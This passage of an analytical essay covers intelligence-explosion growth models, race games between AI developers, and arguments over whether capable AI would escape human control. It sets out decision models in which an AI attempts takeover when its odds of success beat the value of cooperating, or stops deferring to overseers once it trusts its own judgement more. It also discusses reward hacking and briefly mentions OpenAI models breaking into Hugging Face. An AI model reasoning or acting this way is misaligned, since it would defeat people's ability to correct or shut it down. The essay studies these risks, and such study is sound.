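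Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a later assessment in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. It uses Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the ratio for three subfields of AI, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and two of the three extend well below 1 (the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7). Averaging the central values gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

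The λ of 1.40 looks odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas the economic model behind these equations usually assumes that λ is at most 1, because people duplicate each other's work. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is still very fast. But the extra six months is a long time in a process like this one, and it comes from an assumption that the headline ratio doesn't show.

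Chan and colleagues acknowledge the other weaknesses. The data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers. Economists have tested these models on industries growing by a few percent a year, so nobody knows how well they work at the speeds considered here.

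### Computing power and experiments

If AI can match expert researchers at today's running costs, research labour will stop being scarce. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that the computers can generate each day by the about 500,000 that a model needs to do a researcher's day of work. But these AI researchers would all have to share the same computers for their experiments.

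If a bakery with one oven hires a thousand more bakers, it can make much more bread if they find ways to bake good bread without the oven, but if every loaf needs the oven, they have to wait their turn. Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can replace another and zero when the two are only useful in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies and got two opposite answers. In their baseline model, labour and computing power replace each other easily, so a shortage of computers would not stop an explosion. Their other model accounts for experiments growing along with the best AI models. In it, the elasticity is about zero, and extra labour achieves little by itself. The cap in the example above works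 only in the second model. Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at large scale, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Newer theory has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour in research, where every task must be done and some may still need a human. It leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, though computing power is the input a government could most easily restrict.

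### Thorstad's objections

The best-known sceptical case is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. But he rejects the assumption that fast growth will last long enough for intelligence to rise a thousandfold or more.

World population shows how such an assumption can fail. It grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad thinks claims of sustained explosive growth are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite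 after 18 months.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put more people and money into research. His other objections are that the slowest part of a process limits the whole process, that physics sets limits, and that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power.

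The semiconductor example can also be used against the objection. Transistor counts kept doubling for four decades because inputs grew fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. In an automated laboratory, the research itself increases the main input, AI labour. The equation already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas as β, and the dispute is over whether λ is larger. So the objection is a reason to estimate the ratio λ/β, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. The point about the burden of proof is harder to answer. With intervals as wide as Ho and Whitfill's, nobody can be confident that the ratio is above 1 today, much less that it will stay there through ten doublings.

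### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed public figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. In May 2026, the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI.

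Some of the tests concern research itself. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of a measured performance gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

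Anthropic raises many of the doubts itself. Lines of code measure quantity, so the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The speed-up on the training program depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The agents' results did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. In a test of research judgement, the best model proposed a better next step than the human 64% of the time, but these were moments picked because the human had taken a wrong turn. Where the human had chosen well, models did better about 20% of the time.

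Self-reported productivity deserves particular suspicion. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the essay came out while the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

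Even accurate figures for one task would be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up a whole project. If coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it instantaneous, the remaining 60% still takes as long as before, and the project goes only 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become its bottleneck. But the remaining share is shrinking. According to Chan and colleagues, the proportion of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

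### The Epoch Capabilities Index and a threshold

Connecting these figures to the growth equation requires a measure of capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best. In a data insight published in September, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

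On the Epoch index, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds about 15 points. Thorstad's last objection is based on this pattern. *Summary*, an online digest of his paper, gives chess, Go and weather prediction as examples where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. If someone defined intelligence as the exponential of the Epoch index, the same scores would show it growing explosively.

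The choice of scale turns out not to matter for an explosion, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. What matters is the strength of the whole loop, which they get by multiplying three numbers:

1. How much algorithmic efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort. They estimate this at 1, because efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year.
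2. How much research effort rises with one more point on the Epoch index. Call this x.
3. How many points the index gains from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 for each unit of improvement on a logarithmic scale.

Progress accelerates without any increase in human labour or computing power if 1 × x × 6.5 is greater than 1, so x has to be above about 0.15, meaning that each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain over the 16 points between a Claude model of February 2025 and one of 2026, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

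This is the best calculation available, but its result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. One of the listed estimates has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the reported 9% is already above it. On the other hand, the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and research effort may be growing faster than assumed, since OpenAI says the share of its research computing spent on AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Either would count against a self-sustaining loop. The published estimates therefore place AI both above and below the threshold. The companies have the data that would reduce this uncertainty, and governments could require them to publish it.

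An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could quickly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check each result, but improve much more slowly at work that depends on data from the outside world. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They add that politics could stop one, and that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

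### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, the most widely read attempt to turn such numbers into a story. They extrapolated trends in computing power and coding ability, estimated how much each generation of AI would speed up research on the next, and wrote the story one period at a time, based on what would probably happen next. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments.

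In the story, a fictional American company automates coding in early 2027 and most AI research by the autumn, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. Researchers then find evidence that the company's newest system is working against them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using the system, which designs a successor loyal to itself, and in 2030 AI wipes out nearly everyone. In the other, they shut it down, return to models whose reasoning people can read, and build a superintelligence that obeys them, which leaves a very small group with enormous power.

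*AI 2027* is a forecast up to the vote, then gives an ending for each outcome. This is an honest way to handle a decision that could not be predicted, and it makes the paper a better example of the choice view than its reputation as a prophecy suggests. But the story includes only one big choice, which comes very late, when a rival is close behind and the dangerous system is already running. It presents earlier decisions, such as letting AI take over the research at all, as part of the trend.

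The authors have since changed their dates. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than before, mainly because they expected a smaller speed-up from partly automated research. In 2026 four of the five co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Chan and colleagues cite on how countries could verify an agreement to slow AI down.

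### Expert forecasts in late 2026

Demis Hassabis expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, in two to three years, and says he is "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg forecasts "minimal AGI", a lower bar that roughly matches what an ordinary person's mind can do. He gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, a figure Digg reported as provisional in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026).

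Hassabis and Legg are also implicitly predicting that there will be no effective worldwide ban, since one would make their forecasts wrong. This hardly matters for Legg's forecast, because 2028 is only thirteen months away and treaties take longer than that. It matters more for Hassabis's later dates. Christiano's forecast depends on policy in a different way. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for really helping people, and that models are learning to cheat. He therefore assumes that companies will keep training their models in much the same way, and the risk he describes would fall if they found a better one.

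*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen among the common mistakes. Jack Clark's May 2026 prediction, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, is explicitly about what could happen. He gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be powerful enough to build its own successor without help. Whether anyone will let it do so is a separate question, and most forecasters who address it answer by pointing to competition.

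### A race between two developers

Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would keep progress toward the singularity going even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. In his view, any law against the technology would only ensure that somebody else developed it first.

A simple game shows when he would be right. Two developers each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for the developer choosing between the rows.

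| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each developer does best if both slow down, and worst if it slows down alone and the other wins. Let q be the probability that the other developer slows. Slowing is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing is better if 4q is greater than 2 + q, which is true when q is above 2/3.

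So a developer who sees a 50% chance (q) that the other will hold back should race, and one who sees an 80% chance should slow down, even if they agree about everything else. If both expect a race, they will race, and if both expect restraint, they will hold back and both be better off. Describing AI as inevitable is harmful here because each developer who hears it lowers its estimate of q. Vinge's claim is then a self-fulfilling forecast, and a credible inspection system could make it false without changing anybody's goals.

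If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the world economy, racing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 3q. This is more than 4q, the value of slowing down, for every q, so each developer should race even if the other is certain to slow down. Vinge is right about this game, since both developers end up with 2 when they could have had 4, and no amount of trust or better framing helps.

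Changing the payoffs helps. If a government takes 2 points from anyone who races, racing alone is worth 3 and racing together is worth 0. Slowing down is then better unless the other developer is certain to race, in which case the two choices are equal. Repeating the game can also help. Suppose each developer slows down until the other races, then races in every later round. Neither gains by racing first as long as there is at least a one in three chance of another round after each one. But this requires that each can see what the other did and that nobody can win the whole contest in a single round, and neither is safe to assume for AI. Anthropic, which says it would slow down if others verifiably did, points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever continues during a pause "could inherit the lead".

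Which of the two games developers are playing depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and −5 if the winner loses control of its system. With a 20% chance of disaster, the average is 3, which gives the first game again. If the chance is anything above 10%, the average is less than 4, and slowing is better if the other developer also slows. Vinge's governments are in deadly fear, so they would presumably put the chance well above 10%. For them to race anyway, they must fear something else more, such as a rival's victory. If slowing alone is worth −6 instead of 0 in the first game, the required q rises from 2/3 to 8/9. The cadets and staff at West Point who told Chalmers that prevention would only hand AI to a foreign power were making this kind of judgement, which rests on values as well as evidence.

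Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur quoted in Willison (2026), thinks Anthropic's conduct does not match its words. He argues that if the company with the best model believes everyone should slow down, it should stop using that model for frontier research and let others have it. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, and would rather make self-improving AI available to everyone. In terms of the game, he is asking the leader to slow down alone. The leader might do better than the game's payoff of 0, since it starts ahead, but it would soon lose its lead if its rivals raced.

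### How much safety a leader can afford

In *Racing to the precipice*, which first appeared in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a different choice, in which teams cannot stop but each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team whose capability minus its safety level is highest builds the first powerful AI. Safety levels run from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

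Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by dropping its own safety just below s − 0.2. Overtaking is worth about s − 0.2 to that team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is how much the teams hate losing to each other. Overtaking is therefore the better option whenever s is greater than 0.2/e, so the leader cannot go above that level without giving the other team a reason to overtake. With e = 1, the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With e = 0.25, it can choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from e, which talk of a race against an enemy can change.

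Extra teams can also raise the danger, since the leader's margin tends to shrink when there are more rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only just ahead also knows how much safety it has to sacrifice. In the two-developer game, by contrast, knowing that the other side has really slowed down makes slowing worthwhile. Inspections could therefore reduce the danger if they reveal whether a rival is keeping to an agreement, but increase it if they also reveal how close the rival is to winning.

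## The theoretical case that a capable system would escape human direction

In the models of racing developers, disaster is a risk that a careful winner can avoid. If the escape view is right, care would not be enough, because a sufficiently capable system would get around its makers' attempts to correct it. Two pioneers of computing argued about this in *Science* in 1960, and people still disagree over much the same points.

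### Wiener and Samuel

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His main example was an IBM checkers program that analyzed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

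Wiener thought the main danger was timing. People may eventually understand everything a machine does, but too late for their criticism to matter. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about his position, so he can't stand. An off switch is similarly useless to people who don't know when to press it. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they can't interrupt in time, they should be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

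The faster a machine works, the less time people have to stop it. Suppose a machine needs W hours of its own working time to do irreversible damage and works s times as fast as a person. People who need D hours to notice and stop it will be in time only if W/s is greater than D. If W is 1,000, they have 100 hours when s is 10 and 10 hours when s is 100. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the physical world may slow it down.

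People have some say over these numbers. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) recounts that when American nuclear weapons travelled by bomber, the president had two or three hours before the planes reached the point of no return. Governments chose to build missiles, which cut the time for a decision to a few minutes and could not be recalled.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program, replied to Wiener that September. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981) thought history had shown Wiener's fears to be "largely unjustified".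 But few machines in those two decades could learn much, so that history hardly tested Wiener's claims about machines that learn.

Neural networks have undermined most of Samuel's premises. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Its developers write the procedure that adjusts the values, and they choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write the rules the network ends up following and often can't say what those rules are. Everything in the result still has a source, but that doesn't mean anybody intended it. Even Samuel's own program fits his argument badly, since he did not choose the weights it learned. He may still be right that machines have no will, but the escape argument doesn't require one, just as a chess program doesn't need a will to take its opponent's queen.

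His view of blame has lasted better. In 1981 he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings", and Riemer and Peter make a similar point about the phrase "agent going rogue".

Wiener's premises about speed and delayed understanding hold for neural networks. But he assumed that somebody would put a purpose into the machine and that the risk was choosing the wrong one. Developers can choose the right purpose and still fail to put it into a neural network.

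### The modern argument

The argument now usually has three premises:

1. Many different goals would give a system reasons to keep operating and to gain resources.
2. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
3. A system with a large enough advantage in ability would defeat human attempts to correct it.

If all three are true, anyone who builds such a system with present methods will probably lose control of it. The two fullest current statements of this argument, both from 2025, are *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, and *Control Inversion*, a paper by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are concerned about AI smarter than "humanity collectively", not the AI of early 2025, which they found shallow.

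The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable system would have reasons to gain power, and Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence*. For example, a system that runs a greenhouse can't do so while it is switched off, and it can probably do so better with more money and computers. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't fear death. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that people would probably use their power to disable or repair a system with the wrong goals, which gives such a system a reason to disempower them first.

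A system may have a reason to take over without having sufficient reason. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* treats takeover as a choice that a rational system makes only if it sees a realistic chance of success. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the system, a failed attempt 0, and continued cooperation b. The system should try only if its chance of success is greater than b. If cooperation is worth 0.9, it needs a better than 90% chance. People can therefore keep it cooperative by making success unlikely or by making cooperation worth more. As the system becomes more capable, its chance of success approaches 1, and the first method stops working.

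The calculation also assumes that the system would consider a takeover at all. Honest people don't rob shops because they think it is wrong, not because they have calculated the odds of getting caught. Whether an AI system has similar scruples depends on its training, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise.

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a system may learn a goal its developers did not intend. A pupil who wants to understand history and one who only wants good marks may hand in equally good essays for years, until cheating becomes easy and the second pupil cheats. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but also gave them a taste for sugar. Humans later invented calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy that taste without nourishing them, and contraception,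 which lets them have sex without passing on their genes.

The comparison shows that a selection process can miss its target, but not how often a supervised one will. AI developers routinely inspect their results, notice problems and start again, which evolution could not do. AI itself provides better evidence. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, points out that misalignment and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task) have appeared as ordinary properties of AI systems in use, after years of warnings from Aguirre and others. He asks why anyone should then assume that Aguirre's predictions about the future are false. One answer is that the failures so far support the second premise much more than the third, because people noticed them and could still do something about them.

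The idea of a capable system that accepts correction is coherent. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define "shutdown instructability" and show that a system with this property shuts down when it should, preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. Their result partly answers Wiener, who thought a system could not be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. His example was a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master. But defining shutdown instructability does not provide a method for training a network to have it.

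**An advantage too large to correct.** People who defend the third premise often compare a contest with AI to chess. An amateur who plays the best program can't say which move will beat him but can be sure that he will lose. Chess players start with equal pieces, though, and a strong program that starts without its queen and both rooks can lose to a decent amateur. In a contest with AI, people would start with nearly all the world's money, factories and weapons. The more of these they had already handed over, the smaller the advantage in ability AI would need to win.

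Aguirre says control would require people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people would lose a contest against a system that was faster and better at strategy, that differences in speed and depth of thought would make control meaningless even without a contest, and that commercial pressure would weaken any safeguards.

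He illustrates the point about speed with a chief executive whose company runs 50 times as fast as she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. Her staff mean well, but they can't wait for her, so they find ways to get decisions made without her. Clark, who helps run a company that builds such systems, found this "quite persuasive".

Speed alone doesn't put a process beyond human control. American stock exchanges halt trading automatically when the market falls by 7% in a day, so no official has to react as quickly as the trading programs do. The rule works because people wrote it in advance for a danger they had foreseen, and because the market as a whole has no goal of getting around it. Aguirre's case is strongest when speed comes with goals that conflict with ours, so it too depends on the second premise.

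His claim that control fails even without a conflict is more surprising, but a simple model shows how it could be true. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a machine that has the same goals as its owner but is uncertain whether a plan will achieve them. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad one −10 and stopping 0, and the machine estimates that the plan is good with probability p. It can act at once, or it can let the owner decide whether to switch it off, and the owner judges the plan correctly with probability a. If p is 0.6 and a is 0.8, acting is worth 2 on average and deferring is worth 4, so the machine defers. If p rises to 0.95, acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so it acts at once. Deferring is better only when a is greater than p.

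A machine that rightly trusts its own judgement more than ours would have a reason to stop deferring to people, even if its goals were perfect. People would then lose control but get what they wanted, so whether they should mind is partly a question of values. An overconfident machine would have the same reason to stop deferring, but the results would be worse.

Limiting the machine to human concepts doesn't fully solve this either. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines people who do whatever ants would want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. A disease spreads that these people could have stopped if they had spent some time learning about the world, but their idea of serving ants gave them no reason to do so.

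*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model to apply the escape argument to the machines themselves. In the model's "jungle" economy, stronger agents take what they want from weaker ones, so an owner who switches on a stronger AI can lose everything. An AI that considers building a stronger successor faces the same problem and may decide against it, which would be one of Chalmers's motivational defeaters. An intelligence explosion might therefore stop early if neither people nor machines can solve the control problem, but the model includes no restraint on machines that can solve it.

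A last objection is that powerful agents don't always fight. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* uses evolutionary biology and game theory to describe other ways they can coexist. But these patterns occur among agents that are all powerful, and the third premise concerns a system with no equal. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that a much smarter and better organised newcomer usually rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and the weaker party can't undo the result. Coexistence is therefore more plausible for systems near the human level than for those far above it.

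### Losing influence without a rebellion

In their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, Jan Kulveit and colleagues rely on none of the three premises. They start from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems need human workers, audiences and soldiers. People control the systems explicitly through votes and purchases, but that need also gives them implicit control, which AI could remove.

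In the economy, firms pay workers and decide what to make based on what those workers buy. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and firms have less reason to care what ordinary households want. In culture, people have so far made the songs, arguments and news that other people choose from. AI systems could produce most of these, select them and discuss them with the audience. A state that collects its taxes from a few AI companies and polices its streets with machines has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Governments that live on oil revenue already need their citizens' consent less than governments that live on income tax.

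Changes in one area speed up changes in the others, because wealthy companies can pay for persuasion and lobby for favourable laws. Each step may be small. If people hand over a tenth of their remaining decisions every year, they keep 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty, although no single year looks much different from the one before.

Jedlička's complaint that the people in these scenarios hardly react applies here. Retired people are also a counterexample to the idea that influence depends on being needed. They do little paid work, but politicians in most democracies fear them because they vote. It is unclear how long votes would keep their force if the clerks, police officers and soldiers who carry out the results were no longer human.

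People can stay in charge of a system without approving its every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that human agency may come to depend more on keeping authority over a system's objectives, its limits and the procedures for stepping in. For example, a city council that lets AI run its buses still directs them if it sets the priorities and could switch to another system next year. It has lost that power if none of its staff can draw up a timetable any more and it is afraid to go a week without the AI.

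### AI as a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, make the main reply to the escape argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can keep control of it by familiar methods. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In their essay's outline, they describe superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

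Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are far more powerful than their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, mostly because of tools and institutions rather than better brains. A system that does well in tests therefore has no power until somebody connects it to something it can act on. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence always brings a large advantage. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because luck and human resistance limit what any mind can achieve.

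Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use the products and reorganise their work. The last step is slow. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and training around them, which took about forty years. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind what AI can do. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it. Such failures make buyers cautious, so a system would have to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major decisions.

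Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see control as something engineers already achieve in many ways with dangerous systems, including audits, monitoring, limits on access, and fail-safes, rather than as the single contest between people and a mind that the escape argument assumes. None of these methods requires the machine to have good values. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of work. A system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, but they treat this as an engineering problem to be worked on during development and after release.

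How well the reply works depends on whether intelligence and power stay separate. Companies connect AI to tools because that makes it more useful, and Amodei's essay describes models that control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. People therefore have to keep choosing to maintain the separation under competitive pressure. It can also fail without anyone choosing to end it, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

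Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that people will stay in control either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but objects that this doesn't make AI a technology like earlier ones. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan's comments as allowing for something very like AGI within a few decades, able to replace people in much of their work. If so, he and Aguirre disagree less about what AI will eventually be able to do than about how soon it will get there and who will be in control by then. Kulveit's scenario consists of gradual adoption, so it could happen even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace.

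"AI as Normal Technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription, and these parts can affect one another. It predicts slow adoption partly because regulators and courts will insist on safety. A minister who concludes that a normal technology needs no special attention might remove the rules that were slowing it down. That would be a misreading, since the essay's argument doesn't count against laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes, as a review in the online law journal Jotwell points out. But readers often take more from a title than from the argument. The prediction is best read as conditional on people following much of the essay's advice.

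New models can't easily refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology, which is both a strength and a weakness. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in the essay surged, which puzzled its authors. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, told readers persuaded by GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which had never depended on AI being weak. By the same reasoning, the far stronger models of 2026 don't refute it. Fast adoption in important work would be better evidence against it, and the clearest case so far is Anthropic's growing use of AI in its own research. AI companies are the keenest adopters and face few of the rules that slow adoption in hospitals, but recursive self-improvement would also begin at these companies, so an intelligence explosion could start before hospitals had widely adopted AI.

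### Choosing before a threshold that nobody can see

The escape argument, like the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast of what would follow if somebody built a certain kind of system. It leaves open whether anyone should. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's book-length essay, says explicitly that the outcome depends partly on the developers' choices and on the world in which they make them. But people who hold the escape view do rule out building first and correcting later, which is how people have dealt with cars, medicines and most other inventions.

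The choice must then be made before some threshold, which may be hard to recognise. One reader, replying to the essay *There is no red line*, puts it at AGI with "the intelligence and the desire to disempower us". No benchmark measures such a desire, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system lacks it, because a system that had it might behave well too. The subtitle of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 post "AGI is not a milestone" says that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, which would leave nothing to look for. If disempowerment is gradual, there may be no threshold either, and turning back would become steadily harder.

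A hypothetical example shows why experience may not help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next ten generations of AI are all safe. Otherwise, one of them will be the first that could escape, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. The risk from the first generation is therefore 5%. If the first nine turn out to be safe, people can be 91% confident that the whole series is safe, up from 50%. They will rightly feel reassured, but the risk from the next generation will have risen from 5% to 9%.

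This is why some people who hold the escape view demand a ban instead of closer monitoring. If nobody can see the threshold or undo a mistake, the only safe policy is to stop well short of where the threshold might be. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025) invites readers to sign a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. Scientific agreement would answer the escape argument, but the demand for public support concerns who has the authority to decide, so it would still stand if engineers solved the control problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would prevent anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision.

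Someone can accept the argument without supporting a permanent ban. *Control Inversion* recommends no policy, and it allows that people might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence by building systems they had mathematically proved safe and increasing their abilities very slowly. Aguirre thinks this would require almost the reverse of current practice. In *Keep the Future Human*, however, Aguirre (2025) recommends that people "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead.

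Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a ban would also harm people. As *AI is Not Normal Technology* summarises their argument, drastic measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, a licensing system that kept advanced AI in the hands of a few companies and governments would leave everyone else dependent on them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, through measures such as better computer security and disease monitoring that help whether the danger comes from an AI system, a criminal or an accident. This is sensible as long as society can recover from whatever goes wrong. But the escape argument concerns a failure from which society can't recover, so resilience looks sufficient only to people who already doubt the third premise.

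A ban would be easier to keep if developers believed the escape argument. In the earlier game between two developers, one that put its chance of losing control above 10% preferred to slow down if the other did. A developer convinced by Aguirre would put that chance near 100%. It would gain nothing by racing, even against a rival that refused to stop, because coming first would mean causing the disaster itself. It might still race if it thought its engineers were more careful than the rival's and could be the exception. Several AI companies have given this reason for building the technology.

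## Historical evidence: technologies that were refused, delayed or redirected

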